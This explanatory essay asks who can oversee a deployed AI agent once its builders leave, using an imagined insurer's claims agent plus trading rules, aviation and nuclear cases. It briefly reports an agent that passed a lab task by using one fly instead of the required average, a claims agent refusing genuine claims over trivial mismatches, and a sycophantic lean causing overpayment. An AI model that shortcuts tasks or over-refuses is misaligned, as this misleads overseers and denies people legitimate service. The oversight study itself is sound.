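# Who can supervise an AI system after its builders hand it off

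## What changes when the builders hand a system over

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an organisation has to assign people to the job and train them for it. Those people may have built the system, but often their employer bought it, and the engineers who know it best have moved on to other work by the time something breaks.

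### An insurer, a software firm and an AI lab

Suppose an insurer that sells home and car policies buys an AI agent to handle claims. An agent is a language model that can use software tools to carry out a task. This one reads each new claim, looks up the policy, asks the customer for missing documents and estimates the damage. It pays claims of up to €2,000 without human approval and sends larger or doubtful ones to a human claims handler with a recommendation.

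An AI lab trained the language model inside the agent, and the software firm that sells the agent pays for access to the model through an API, an interface that lets one company's programs call another's. The software firm wrote the agent's standing instructions, chose its tools and tested it on old claims. The insurer's IT team then connected it to the policy database and the payment system, and gave it the company's claims manual to consult. A builder is any person or organisation that designed, trained or assembled the system, so this agent has three builders in a chain, including the insurer, even though the insurer's managers would call their company the customer.

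Real insurers work in much this way. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that they rely heavily on outside providers, either buying finished products or building on pre-trained models. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, 21% of respondents retrain a model on their own data and 27% use the model exactly as it comes, which suggests that most do at least some building themselves. Agents made up only 84 of the 957 uses in the survey, and most were in early development. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) lists several products launched since, including one from the Paris firm Shift Technology. AXA Switzerland was one of its first buyers, according to Coverager's *AXA Switzerland adopts Shift Claims*, and Microsoft presents Shift as a customer that uses OpenAI's models through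 Microsoft's cloud. The chain can also be shorter. The American insurer Travelers seems to have worked with OpenAI's models directly for the telephone assistant described in Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026).

### What each builder can see once the agent is live

For three months the software firm's engineers sit with the invented insurer's staff and read the agent's decisions. Then they leave. That is the handoff: the point at which day-to-day responsibility for a running system passes from its builders to others. (Research on aircraft and self-driving cars uses "handoff" or "handover" differently, for the moment when a machine gives control back to a human in mid-task.)

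From here on, the insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Its claims handlers are the operators, who run the system day to day and did not build it. The supervisor is whoever has the job of noticing that the system is failing and acting on it. The supervisor could be a claims handler, an engineer at the software firm, or somebody outside both companies.

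| Builder | What its people know | What they can see after the handoff | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab | How they trained the model, and where it tends to fail across all uses | Single requests and the text attached to them, but not what happens to the claim | The model |
| Software firm | Why the instructions, tools and payment limit are as they are | Whatever logs the contract lets them collect | The instructions and tools |
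| Insurer | Its policies and customers, and how the IT team connected the agent | Claims, payments, complaints and the agent's recommendations | The payment limit, the agent's access to data, and whether it runs at all |

The lab's position is the easiest to document, because one lab has described it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers studied nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through the company's API. They could examine each action individually but could not reliably group the actions into sessions. When an agent ordered a financial trade, they could not tell whether the trade went through. The same researchers could follow whole pieces of work from start to finish in Claude Code, a programming agent, because Anthropic runs that product itself.

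A lab can't easily tell how many of its customers' agents have a human supervisor. Anthropic estimated that 73% of agent actions had some human involvement. Its researchers treat such estimates as an upper bound, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. But they also say that customers may review an agent's work later, where the lab can't see it, which would make the true figure higher.

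The insurer has the opposite difficulty, because it can see little of what happens upstream. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" to describe how little a company can see of the chain beyond the firms it has contracts with. The hypothetical insurer has a contract with the software firm but not with the lab, so if the lab changes the model, the claims handlers may find out from a run of odd decisions. Other parties may not have the full picture either. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages.

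Better disclosure would help with part of this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user may not learn of a risk that arose upstream. A supplier may know of the risk but withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not know that it created a risk. Or the risk may come from how the parts interact and so appear only in use. Suppose the insurer's manual tells staff to settle small water claims quickly, the software firm's instructions tell the agent to follow the customer's manual, and the lab's model leans slightly towards agreeing with whoever is writing to it. Each looks harmless alone, but together they lead the agent to pay for leaks that are years old, a risk the builders could not have included in the handoff documents because none of them knew about it.

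### Approving, watching and auditing

A supervisor can check the agent's work before it takes effect, while it is going on, or after it has finished. At the insurer, a handler might approve every payment before it goes out, someone might watch the flow of decisions and interrupt when something looks wrong, or an auditor might check 200 closed claims at the end of each month. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a person who approves or completes parts of the work as "in the loop" and one who monitors from a distance and interrupts when necessary as "on the loop".

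The EU's data protection supervisor, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), treats oversight of the live system as the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. But an insurer whose handlers must approve every output automates very little, and people seem to rely less on manual approval as they gain experience anyway. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users with 750 sessions. Over a similar increase in experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%.

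Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approval to active monitoring. That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works, but less certain for a claims handler, because checking whether a ceiling stain came from last week's storm takes about the same expertise as deciding the claim. Anthropic's researchers expect the shift to be slower, or to look different, in work of that kind.

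Auditing comes too late for the claim in question, though it can catch errors that nobody noticed at the time. Auditors also have to check how the system reached its answer, as well as the answer itself. Passi and Singh followed a biology laboratory that tested agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compute the average speed of each fruit fly in a video and then average across the flies. It used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed, until the researchers reviewed its method. An insurer's auditor who compared only the sums paid could miss the same kind of fault.

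Reading the agent's path takes time, however. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, over this trivia question. Claims handlers know how to approve a payment, but they are much less equipped to audit a log like that, and the people who could read it easily left at the handoff.

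### Four conditions, and what the handoff does to them

Passi and Singh set out four components of effective oversight: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the means to intervene in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet in the products they examined, builders mostly offered ways to intervene and neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

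At the insurer, the greatest loss is knowledge. The software firm's engineers leave with their understanding of how the agent came to work as it does, and the handlers start with a manual and what they learned in three months. The handlers do know far more about claims than the engineers did, which helps. Observation also becomes fragmented. During the trial, one group in one room could see the agent's instructions, its steps and the resulting payment. Afterwards, different companies hold different parts of this information, and somebody has to ask for them.

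Control is also divided. The claims manager can lower the payment limit or cut the agent off from the payment system, but cannot rewrite the agent's instructions, let alone alter the model.

The handoff has mixed effects on intervention. The insurer's staff are on site and have the authority to switch the agent off, so the handoff may make stopping it quicker. Repair is slower because the handlers have to persuade the software firm that there is a fault, and the firm may then have to take it up with the lab. Until the fault is fixed, the insurer must either process its claims by hand or leave the faulty agent running, and a manager with a backlog will be somewhat tempted to keep using it.

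The four components do not include that pull as a separate item. The EDPS uses a different list of four, from Sterz and colleagues. It overlaps with Passi and Singh's on information and the means to override, but adds that the operator must have real authority to override and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are actually trying to reduce the risk. The EDPS's example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could in theory override them, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. An insurer that pays its handlers by the number of claims they close would risk the same result, even with good logs.

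Passi and Singh drew their cases from scientists who were experts in the task and had set out to find the agent's mistakes. They did not measure whether teams with all four components catch more failures than teams with two. Their list is useful for locating a weakness, but it does not show how important each component is relative to the others.

### Knowing why, knowing what to expect, and knowing without being able to say

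One kind of knowledge is design knowledge, which is knowing how and why a system was made as it is, including what its builders tried and rejected. The reason for the €2,000 limit is an example. In testing, the software firm's engineers noticed that larger claims came with long repair estimates, and that the agent tended to copy the total without checking it against the price list. They added an instruction to check every line, but the agent then began to refuse genuine claims over trivial mismatches, so they removed the instruction and set the limit instead. A manager who knows the limit only as a number on a settings page may well raise it to €5,000 to clear a backlog.

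Functional knowledge is knowing how to expect a system to behave under different conditions, without knowing its code or training. After a year, one of the insurer's handlers knows that the agent handles broken windscreens dependably but does poorly on water damage when the customer's letter mentions two separate leaks, because it tends to merge them into one. She knows which files to check, although she has never seen the agent's instructions and could not explain the fault.

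People may hold either sort of knowledge without having written it down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can ride a bicycle without being able to say how she keeps her balance. Polanyi's explanation is that in any skilled act a person relies on many particulars while attending to the whole they add up to. People can report what they attend to but are unsure or ignorant of what they rely on, and a particular loses its meaning when they turn their full attention to it. A handler who glances at a file and feels that the agent has misread it is in this position. If asked for the rule, she will offer one, but it will probably cover only some of the cases she would catch.

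Tacit knowledge, in the wider sense now common, is skill or understanding that people use but have not written down and may be unable to state in full. This covers much more than skills like that of Polanyi's cyclist, who cannot fully explain how he keeps his balance. The reason for the €2,000 limit is tacit only because nobody recorded it, and an engineer could have explained it in two minutes before she left. The handler's ability to spot a misread file is tacit in Polanyi's stricter sense, because she could not explain all of it even in an exit interview.

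The software firm's engineers could keep supervising the insurer's agent after the handover, as engineers do at some algorithmic trading firms. The claims handlers could supervise it instead, given proper training. Or several parties could divide the work, roughly as Passi and Singh propose when they ask builders to make agents inspectable and deployers to give supervisors the time and authority to act. These options differ on whether a supervisor needs design knowledge or can manage with functional knowledge, how much of either can pass from one group to another, how quickly a supervisor loses that knowledge afterwards, and who will pay for people to watch a system that works most of the time.

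## The case for builders supervising what they built

Suppose the software firm's engineers had stayed on. Five months after launch, the insurer's agent begins to overpay small claims for water damage. An engineer who still reads its decisions notices that the payments match the repair firms' estimates to the cent. She recognises the copying fault from testing, which was the reason for the €2,000 limit. A claims handler would probably notice only that payments were slightly higher that week.

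The engineer also has a good idea of where to look. She runs the same claims through last month's version of the agent's instructions and finds that a recent change in wording brought the fault back. She reverses the change and tests the agent on the old claims she used before launch. A handler who suspected the same fault would still have to convince the software firm.

People may also build an agent more carefully if they know they will be called when it fails. An engineer who expects to diagnose it at 3 a.m. has a reason to make it record how it calculated each sum. This feature is tedious to add, and few customers would think to ask for it.

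Amazon required developers to run the software they built. Under the older arrangement, developers handed their software off to a separate operations staff. In a 2006 magazine interview, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, said that giving developers responsibility for operations had greatly improved the company's services, both for customers and technically. The AWS News Blog's *ACM Queue: Interview with Amazon's Werner Vogels* quotes the main passage. In a blog comment from the same year, preserved in *Werner Vogels: You build it; you run it*, he wrote that Amazon had no separate operations department: "you build it; you run it". He admitted that running one's own software is "painful at times" but argued that it brings developers into direct contact with customers and makes them more inventive about automating the work.

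This is an executive's account of his own company's policy, and he did not compare teams that followed the rule with teams that didn't. The incentive also depends on how much the builder suffers from a failure. Amazon's developers lose sleep when their service breaks, but the software firm loses very little when the insurer overpays for a leak, unless the contract makes the firm share the loss.

### What the rules ask of a trading firm

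Algorithmic trading, in which a computer program decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size, is a better test of the argument. Many of the firms that do it write their own software and trade with their own money, so a fault costs them directly and quickly. A fault can also disrupt the market for everyone else, so regulators have specified in some detail who must monitor the trading.

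In Europe the main text is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*. People in the industry still call it RTS 6, from its draft name, "Regulatory Technical Standard 6". It took effect in January 2018, and the UK kept it after Brexit.

RTS 6 requires a firm to employ people who understand its algorithms, but it does not require the people who wrote an algorithm to watch it. Under Article 3, the firm needs enough staff with technical knowledge of its algorithms, the strategies behind them, the ways to monitor and test them, and the firm's legal duties. The firm must keep those skills up to date through training and evaluate them regularly. Article 2 requires less of compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law. They need "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate and must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge.

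Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and either the risk management function or an independent risk control function to monitor every algorithm while the firm is sending orders. Staff of the independent function can work for another company, but they must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. The firm's monitoring system must send an automatic alert within five seconds of any event that a person needs to look at.

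*Organizational Ignorance* (Lange, 2016), a study of high-frequency trading, reports that some firms had cut the time it takes to send an order between New York and Chicago to about eight milliseconds. An alert that arrives after five seconds takes more than 600 times as long, and the person who receives it still has to read it. RTS 6 therefore requires automatic limits, and the human supervisor deals with whatever passes through them. Under Article 15, a firm's systems must block orders that are too large or too far from a set price range. They must also disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

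Article 12 requires the firm to have a "kill functionality" in case things still go wrong, so that it can immediately cancel any or all orders that have not yet gone through. The firm must also be able to trace each order to its algorithm and trader, so that it can stop one program without stopping them all. The kill function cannot undo completed trades, and using it may leave the firm holding shares it never meant to buy, so Article 14 also requires a plan to manage those positions. The insurer would be in much the same situation, because its manager could cancel payments still in the queue but would have to ask customers to return any already sent.

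Practice seems to vary more than the wording of the rules suggests. For *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, Culley (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners in 2021, including 13 senior people at investment firms and three regulators. Several said their firm had a kill switch, but some meant a chain of people stepping in and others meant part of the automated system. One manager said his firm had no kill switch as such and did not need to worry about it because it did not trade on its own account.

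Some of Culley's interviewees also doubted the value of real-time monitoring. A specialist at a company that sells surveillance software preferred to review trades the next day, when he could see how the price had moved after a suspicious order. This makes sense for detecting market manipulation, since the pattern may not exist until later, but a next-day review can't stop an algorithm stuck in a loop of mistaken purchases.

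### The person at the screen

In *Automation and Affect*, the sociologist Robert Seyfert describes this work from inside the trading room. Between 2014 and 2016, before RTS 6 took effect, he visited 25 companies in Europe, North America and Asia and talked to about 50 people. Most worked at high-frequency firms, which send very large numbers of orders at great speed. These firms traded their own money and usually had five to a hundred employees.

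Seyfert found only one case of an algorithm trading with little or no human attention, and that was in a slow market. Elsewhere, people sat in front of banks of monitors all day. Most of the firms he talked to traded in both Europe and North America and kept the desk open from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. GMT. Some ran three consecutive shifts and sent in replacements even for lunch and toilet breaks. When he interviewed one head of trade over lunch, the traders grew irritated because the head of trade also organised the changeover and their break was getting shorter.

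The trader at the screen follows the orders, the profits and losses, the state of the network connections and the news. Much of the job is noticing when the market no longer resembles the conditions the algorithm was made for. If rumours of a takeover circulate, the trader may widen the gap between the firm's buying and selling prices for that share, or stop quoting prices for it. On 6 March 2015, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its jobs figures 62 seconds late. An algorithm that relied on having those figures on time could have started trading on a false premise, so a trader would have had to hold it back or change its settings.

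Traders can change settings, take an algorithm out of the market, and sometimes raise the limit on orders if they see a chance of profit. They may not override certain protective limits, some of which the exchanges also monitor.

Several firms added sound to the screens. In one trading room, a doorbell meant a small trade, a steam engine meant a large one, and a siren meant that the system had placed an order and immediately canceled it. At one firm, the head of trade followed the market from his office next door by listening. When an algorithm sold about 1,500 lots during an interview, he jumped up and went to check with the trader at the screen, whereas an insurer that noticed something equally odd would have to open a support ticket.

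Seyfert found that the trader at the screen may know little about the algorithm's code, but has to know what behaviour to expect from it in different kinds of market. This is functional knowledge, like the experienced claims handler's.

But some of what Seyfert's traders needed to know was close to design knowledge. One kind of strategy loses small sums in normal times and earns them back, with a profit, in rare market events. A trader who knew only the daily results would think the algorithm was failing and might switch it off shortly before the event it was built for. To supervise such a strategy, the trader has to know why its builders accepted the losses, even if he has never read the code.

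### Firms that split the knowledge on purpose

Even in such a small firm, traders may not know how its algorithms work. Lange observed five high-frequency trading firms, for periods ranging from a few hours to six weeks, and interviewed 82 traders and other people in the industry, including compliance officers and lawyers. When she sat with traders at their desks and asked how their systems worked, they often said they did not know. At first she suspected them of keeping secrets, but a lawyer who served the industry told her that they might really not know.

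In a typical team, a trader with a mathematical background devises a strategy and expresses it as a formula. Developers turn the formula into code, sometimes without seeing the whole strategy. A separate risk and capital team keeps orders within price limits, catches typing errors, and sets the losses at which the system should stop trading.

Managers organize traders and developers in two main ways. In what Lange calls the horizontal model, the trader and the developers produce the strategy together, and all of them know the whole strategy. In the vertical model, developers may work for several traders at once and see only fragments of each strategy. The fastest firms mostly chose the vertical model. They keep their code short and simple to save time, which also makes it easy to steal. A lawyer told Lange that theft is very hard to prove and that by the time it is proved, the code is already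 in use elsewhere. Firms with complicated strategies had less to fear, because a rival would struggle to use them. Some firms combined the two models, or gave people access to more of the code the longer they stayed.

Lange's interviewees said that splitting knowledge under the vertical model made it harder for a firm to accumulate it and for traders and developers to learn from one another. One trader said that working this way is "like trying to do a jigsaw with no picture in it". A partner at a company that provides technology to these firms told her that in some cases even the head of trading did not know exactly what an algorithm was doing. The model does make it easier to assign blame after a fault, because managers know who worked on which part of the code and when. But if the fault comes from how two parts of the code interact, there may be nobody at the firm who can explain it quickly.

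Lange may overstate how little the traders knew because, by her own account, they considered not knowing part of how a high-frequency trader should behave. One turned off the screen that showed his code before he let her watch him trade. She could not have read the code, but he did not want colleagues to see him sharing it. Later, when everyone else had gone home, he explained in great detail how he had built the system. Her study also predates RTS 6, which requires European firms to employ enough people with technical knowledge of their algorithms, though the rules do not require any one of them to understand a whole system.

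### How far the developers really supervise

Trading firms supervise their own systems. Whether their developers do is less clear, because the work falls to several groups of people. Put together, the rules and the two studies suggest roughly this division:

| Role | What they know | When they look | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The code, or a part of it | Mostly before launch and after trading | Rewrite the algorithm, subject to review |
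| Trader | What the algorithm should do in which market | Continuously | Change settings, stop the algorithm |
| Risk staff | The firm's limits, and enough about the strategies to follow up an alert | Continuously | Block orders, challenge the trader |
| Compliance staff | How the algorithms work in general terms | Mostly the next day | Investigate, report to the exchange or regulator |

Traders are often builders too. In the firms Lange studied, the trader at the screen had usually devised the strategy, which counts as designing the system even if somebody else wrote the code. This is less true where the desk runs in shifts, because the person who devised a strategy cannot be there thirteen hours a day. Article 11 of RTS 6 also implies that the two roles are partly separate, because it requires firms to tell the trader in charge about any change to how a system functions. That would be unnecessary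 if traders made all the changes themselves.

Trading supports "you build it, you run it" less strongly than it first appears, because at many desks the person watching the system could not repair it. But these firms do have a builder within reach who works for the same employer, has the right to change the system, and has a strong interest in doing so before it loses more money. The insurer's handlers lost all of that when the engineers left. A contract could perhaps restore most of it without asking engineers to read claims all day, as long as somebody at the insurer knew when to call them.

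### Algorithms that firms buy

Trading firms that buy or rent their algorithms are in a position closer to the insurer's. Article 4 leaves them fully responsible for complying with the rules and requires them to have enough knowledge and documentation of the software to do so.

In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial markets in the UK, examined ten firms of different sizes that trade on their own account. Most used their own algorithms and tested them in their own simulated markets, sometimes with data from past periods of stress. Firms that used somebody else's algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some of these firms lacked a good technical understanding of how the algorithms had been developed.

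Culley explains that firms accept this because most of them cannot afford to develop such systems themselves. One manager complained that costs were spiralling because a few vendors had bought up the rest. At one UK firm, the American parent company, which worked under different rules, chose the suppliers. Culley also cites Coombs's earlier study of the German high-frequency trading law, a law that inspired much of RTS 6. Some small firms in that study openly admitted that they were breaking the law because they did not understand algorithms that other companies had written.

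In its February 2026 *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the EU's financial markets regulator (ESMA, 2026) expects a firm to keep adequate understanding and control of the design, testing and operation of the algorithms it uses, whoever made them. The firm's contract with a vendor should give it access to test documents and records, and allow it to suspend or end the trading without the vendor's consent. The briefing is not binding, but national regulators are likely to use it when they inspect firms.

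ESMA concedes that a firm may lack direct control over a vendor's system. The firm can then meet the technical requirements it cannot handle itself by having the vendor promise in the contract that the system complies. The firm must still help set the limits that block bad orders. This is reasonable, because a firm that doesn't know how an algorithm works can still decide how much money it is prepared to lose, just as the insurer's manager can choose a payment limit. But a vendor's promise doesn't help the trader at the screen tell a fault from an unusual market.

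The comparison between in-house and bought algorithms therefore shows a gap in knowledge, but not that bought algorithms fail more often, since neither Culley nor the FCA compared incident numbers. Culley's interviewees could not recall any incident caused by a failure of pre-launch checks. Firms that buy algorithms also tend to be smaller and have less money for staff, so some of the gap might remain even if they wrote their own software.

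Having written a system may also give a firm less of an advantage in supervising it when part of the system learns from data. ESMA notes that some firms now use neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then act on, often without human intervention. It warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change in behaviour that nobody has tested. The people who retrain such a model know what they did to it, which helps when they look for the cause of a problem, but they may be no better than the trader at predicting what it will do next.

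### Builders as judges of their own work

The engineer who recognises a fault early is also best able to explain it away. Seyfert's traders sometimes had to sit through long losing periods because they trusted the strategy. The same trust could keep a broken algorithm running, and for the first few days an outsider would struggle to tell patience from denial. Builders also make simple mistakes. At the trading firm Knight Capital, the firm's own technicians accidentally put untested algorithms into operation.

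Builders also have a conflict of interest. A trader whose algorithm is making money has little reason to ask whether it is disrupting the market, because others bear most of the damage. One manager told Culley that his firm had deliberately slowed down some algorithms to avoid the more burdensome requirements, which took knowledge of both the code and the rules. When ESMA consulted the industry on its trading rules, some respondents wanted a dedicated team, separate from the developers, to do the testing.

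The second watcher in Article 16 is the main answer to this problem, and ESMA has since clarified who qualifies. The head of a trading desk does not, because they are not independent of the traders on it. An IT department does not either, because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. ESMA also expects firms to have "hard blocks", limits that no trader can override alone, and to involve risk and compliance staff in any proposed change to them.

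Even so, this is not a fully independent check, which would require reviewers who neither built the system nor profit from running it. Risk staff usually work for the company that makes money from the algorithm. Regulators are more independent, but Culley points out that they lack the resources to scrutinise every firm's systems, which is why RTS 6 leaves so much of the oversight to the firms.

The second watcher also has to know enough to disagree. A senior compliance professional told Culley that most people in his field have no background in algorithmic trading, so they rely on what the programmer tells them. Another thought that very few people besides the trading desk and the developers would understand even the basics of what each algorithm did. A third, who had worked on algorithmic compliance for much of his career, said, "I can't read code". A senior manager on the business side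 said that trading staff would "pull the wool over the eyes of compliance people".

RTS 6 may even encourage this dependence. Under it, compliance staff must have a general understanding and get the rest from technical experts, who are often the people they are supposed to check. But four years after Culley's interviews, the FCA found that compliance staff at some firms had very strong technical knowledge and questioned developers hard before launch about how an algorithm would behave in the market. At other firms, compliance staff knew too little to challenge much. The FCA looked at only ten firms, too few to tell which is more common, but the first group shows that a person can learn enough to question the builders without being one of them.

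Firms have tried several ways to get design knowledge to the people who check their algorithms. One of Culley's interviewees wanted exams for people who monitor algorithms, and he preferred to recruit compliance staff from the trading or programming floors. These recruits understand the design and are no longer paid to defend the system, although they may go easy on former colleagues. Many firms also keep a register of their algorithms. The better registers the FCA saw described how each algorithm was supposed to behave and named the people allowed to operate it. Culley's interviewees found their registers only partly useful, because even a plain-language entry takes some knowledge to write and to read. Still, a checker can use a description written before launch to hold the programmer to account when the algorithm behaves differently.

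### From one firm to thousands of customers

A firm that trades its own money has to supervise only its own systems, but the software firm might sell its claims agent to 3,000 companies. If each customer's agent raised two alerts a day and an engineer needed 15 minutes to deal with each, the alerts would take 1,500 hours of work a day. That would occupy nearly 190 full-time engineers, more people than most of the firms in Seyfert's study employed in total. His traders noticed most of what they did notice by watching continuously, which would be harder to provide than responses to alerts.

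Amazon's storage service S3 is only partial evidence that builders can cope with this. According to a later interview with Vogels (Killalea, 2020), S3 consisted of eight smaller services when it launched in 2006 and of 262 by 2019. If each of those still has a team that both builds and runs it, the rule can survive enormous growth. But Amazon runs S3 itself, for all its customers, and can repair a fault for everyone at once. Failure is also fairly simple to define for S3, because a customer's file is either there or it isn't. Whether an insurer paid too much for a wet ceiling is harder to judge, because the answer depends on that insurer's policy, its manual and the ceiling.

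Repair scales well. One of Culley's interviewees said that a vendor can make a single change for 100 clients that each would otherwise have to make separately. A software firm that finds the copied repair totals at one insurer can correct the instructions for all of them. It can also compare customers, and may see that a fault which looks like bad luck at one company has appeared at 40. These are good reasons to keep builders involved after a handoff, and Culley even proposes that regulators supervise the vendors of trading software directly. None of this requires the builder to watch every customer's agent all day.

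Brokers already face a version of this problem. Some offer direct electronic access, which lets clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's own trading code. Many of those orders come from algorithms that the broker has never seen. Clients guard their source code, and one person told Culley that there would be too much of it to check carefully. Article 20 of RTS 6 therefore requires the broker to monitor every client's orders in real time and apply its own limits to them, separately from whatever the client does. Only the broker may change those limits.

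This works for an order that is far too large, whoever wrote the algorithm, but less well for a long series of ordinary orders that make no sense for that client. The software firm could similarly cap each customer's daily payments and set an alert for when the total jumps. That would catch an agent that paid the same claim 500 times, but it would probably miss one that paid for old leaks at a normal rate, because each payment would look fine to anyone who did not know the house, the policy or the usual price of a ceiling.

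## The case for trained operators who did not build the system

The insurer's claims handlers know the policy and what a ceiling usually costs, and if they are unsure about the house, they can phone the owner or send someone to look. A handler who sees mould around the stain in a customer's photograph can tell that the leak did not start last week. An engineer at the software firm probably wouldn't open that photograph unless somebody complained.

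Many of an AI system's mistakes concern a single claim or patient and don't show up in the monthly totals. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A developer who studies its results across many patients may notice its accuracy falling, but the radiologist reading one patient's scan can correct the report before another doctor acts on it.

The radiologist also has the authority to do so. A vendor's engineer who wanted to halt the insurer's payments would need the insurer's permission, and somebody else would have to explain the delay to customers with water damage. Operators also have less reason than builders to defend the design, since it isn't theirs. Every insurer that buys the agent already employs operators.

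Airlines and nuclear plants have relied for decades on trained operators who did not build the systems they run. On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris cut wiring and damaged other systems. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through the warnings on their displays, then tested how the aircraft handled and landed it with all 469 people on board unhurt. None of the crew had designed the A380, but they knew how it should respond and were on board when the engine failed.

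### How pilots and reactor operators qualify

An airline captain needs a general pilot's licence and a type rating, which is a qualification for one type of aircraft. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators more narrowly, for a particular plant.

| | US airline captain | US reactor operator |
|---|---|---|
| What the qualification covers | One aircraft type, which may include several related models | One named plant |
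| How the candidate qualifies | Oral exam and flight test, usually in a simulator | Written exam, simulator test and questions during a walk through the plant |
| Later checks | A check or simulator session about every six months | An operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years |
| Recent practice | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | At least seven eight-hour shifts, or five of twelve hours, every quarter |
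| Help from engineers | The airline's maintenance centre, by radio or data link | An engineering adviser on shift and the plant's technical staff |

The rules on recent practice exist because manual skill fades. Simulators let people rehearse failures that are too rare or too dangerous to practise on the real machine. A pilot may fly for 30 years without losing an engine on take-off, but will have handled that failure dozens of times in a simulator.

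Written procedures leave an operator less to work out under pressure. Pilots learn a few urgent steps by heart and read the rest from a checklist. The procedures also record some of the designers' reasoning as a list of actions, which someone who did not design the system can use without the calculations behind them.

All this training produces functional knowledge. A pilot learns what each system does, what it depends on and what the crew will see if it fails, but does not need to know how an engineer sized the hydraulic pump. Much of the training material, however, comes from the aircraft's builder, which provides the data for the simulators, drafts the manuals and proposes to the regulator what pilots need to learn about a new model. If the builder leaves something out, the pilot and the examiner may both miss it.

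### Three Mile Island and the engineer on shift

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out when the valve was signalled to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed. Another instrument showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. The operators had learned to treat this as a sign of too much water, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor core melted.

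The operators were licensed, and their training met the NRC's standards at the time. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, found that the training had not prepared them for a serious accident. Their simulator could not show the water level rising while pressure fell, which is what they faced that morning.

Engineers at the reactor's builder, Babcock & Wilcox, knew about this problem. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back the water while a relief valve was stuck open. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the valve in time. Five months later, a senior engineer at the company wrote a memo urging colleagues to give operators clear instructions about this mistake, but the company sent out no new instructions.

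Among many other changes, the NRC required every operating plant to have a shift technical advisor with a degree in engineering or science, or the equivalent, who had also studied the plant's design and its behaviour in accidents. The advisor had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes. The job was to assess what was happening and advise the shift supervisor, without operating the controls or taking command.

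The shift technical advisor works for the plant's owner and did not build the reactor. The NRC created the post because procedures and functional knowledge had not been enough, at least with the training of the 1970s. When the instruments gave contradictory signals, somebody had to reason from how the reactor worked. The NRC brought that knowledge into the control room by having plants train someone in it, without requiring Babcock & Wilcox to keep its designers on site.

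The NRC intended the separate post to last only until plants had trained their supervisors better and improved their control rooms. In 1985 it said it preferred that plants give the role to a senior operator who also had the engineering education. Combining the roles helps because a supervisor under pressure can ignore an advisor who has no authority. But the person best able to stand back and think may then be busy giving orders.

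It is hard to tell how much the advisors contributed to safety, because the NRC also changed the control rooms, simulators and emergency procedures in the same years. The new procedures told operators how to respond to symptoms such as falling pressure, so they could protect the core before identifying the fault.

### What Boeing left out of the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and a wrong reading from that sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down in normal flight.

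Airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In 2016, Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who decided on training agreed, unaware that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful than originally designed. Pilots who already flew the older 737 qualified for the MAX with a short course on a computer.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep the training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee.

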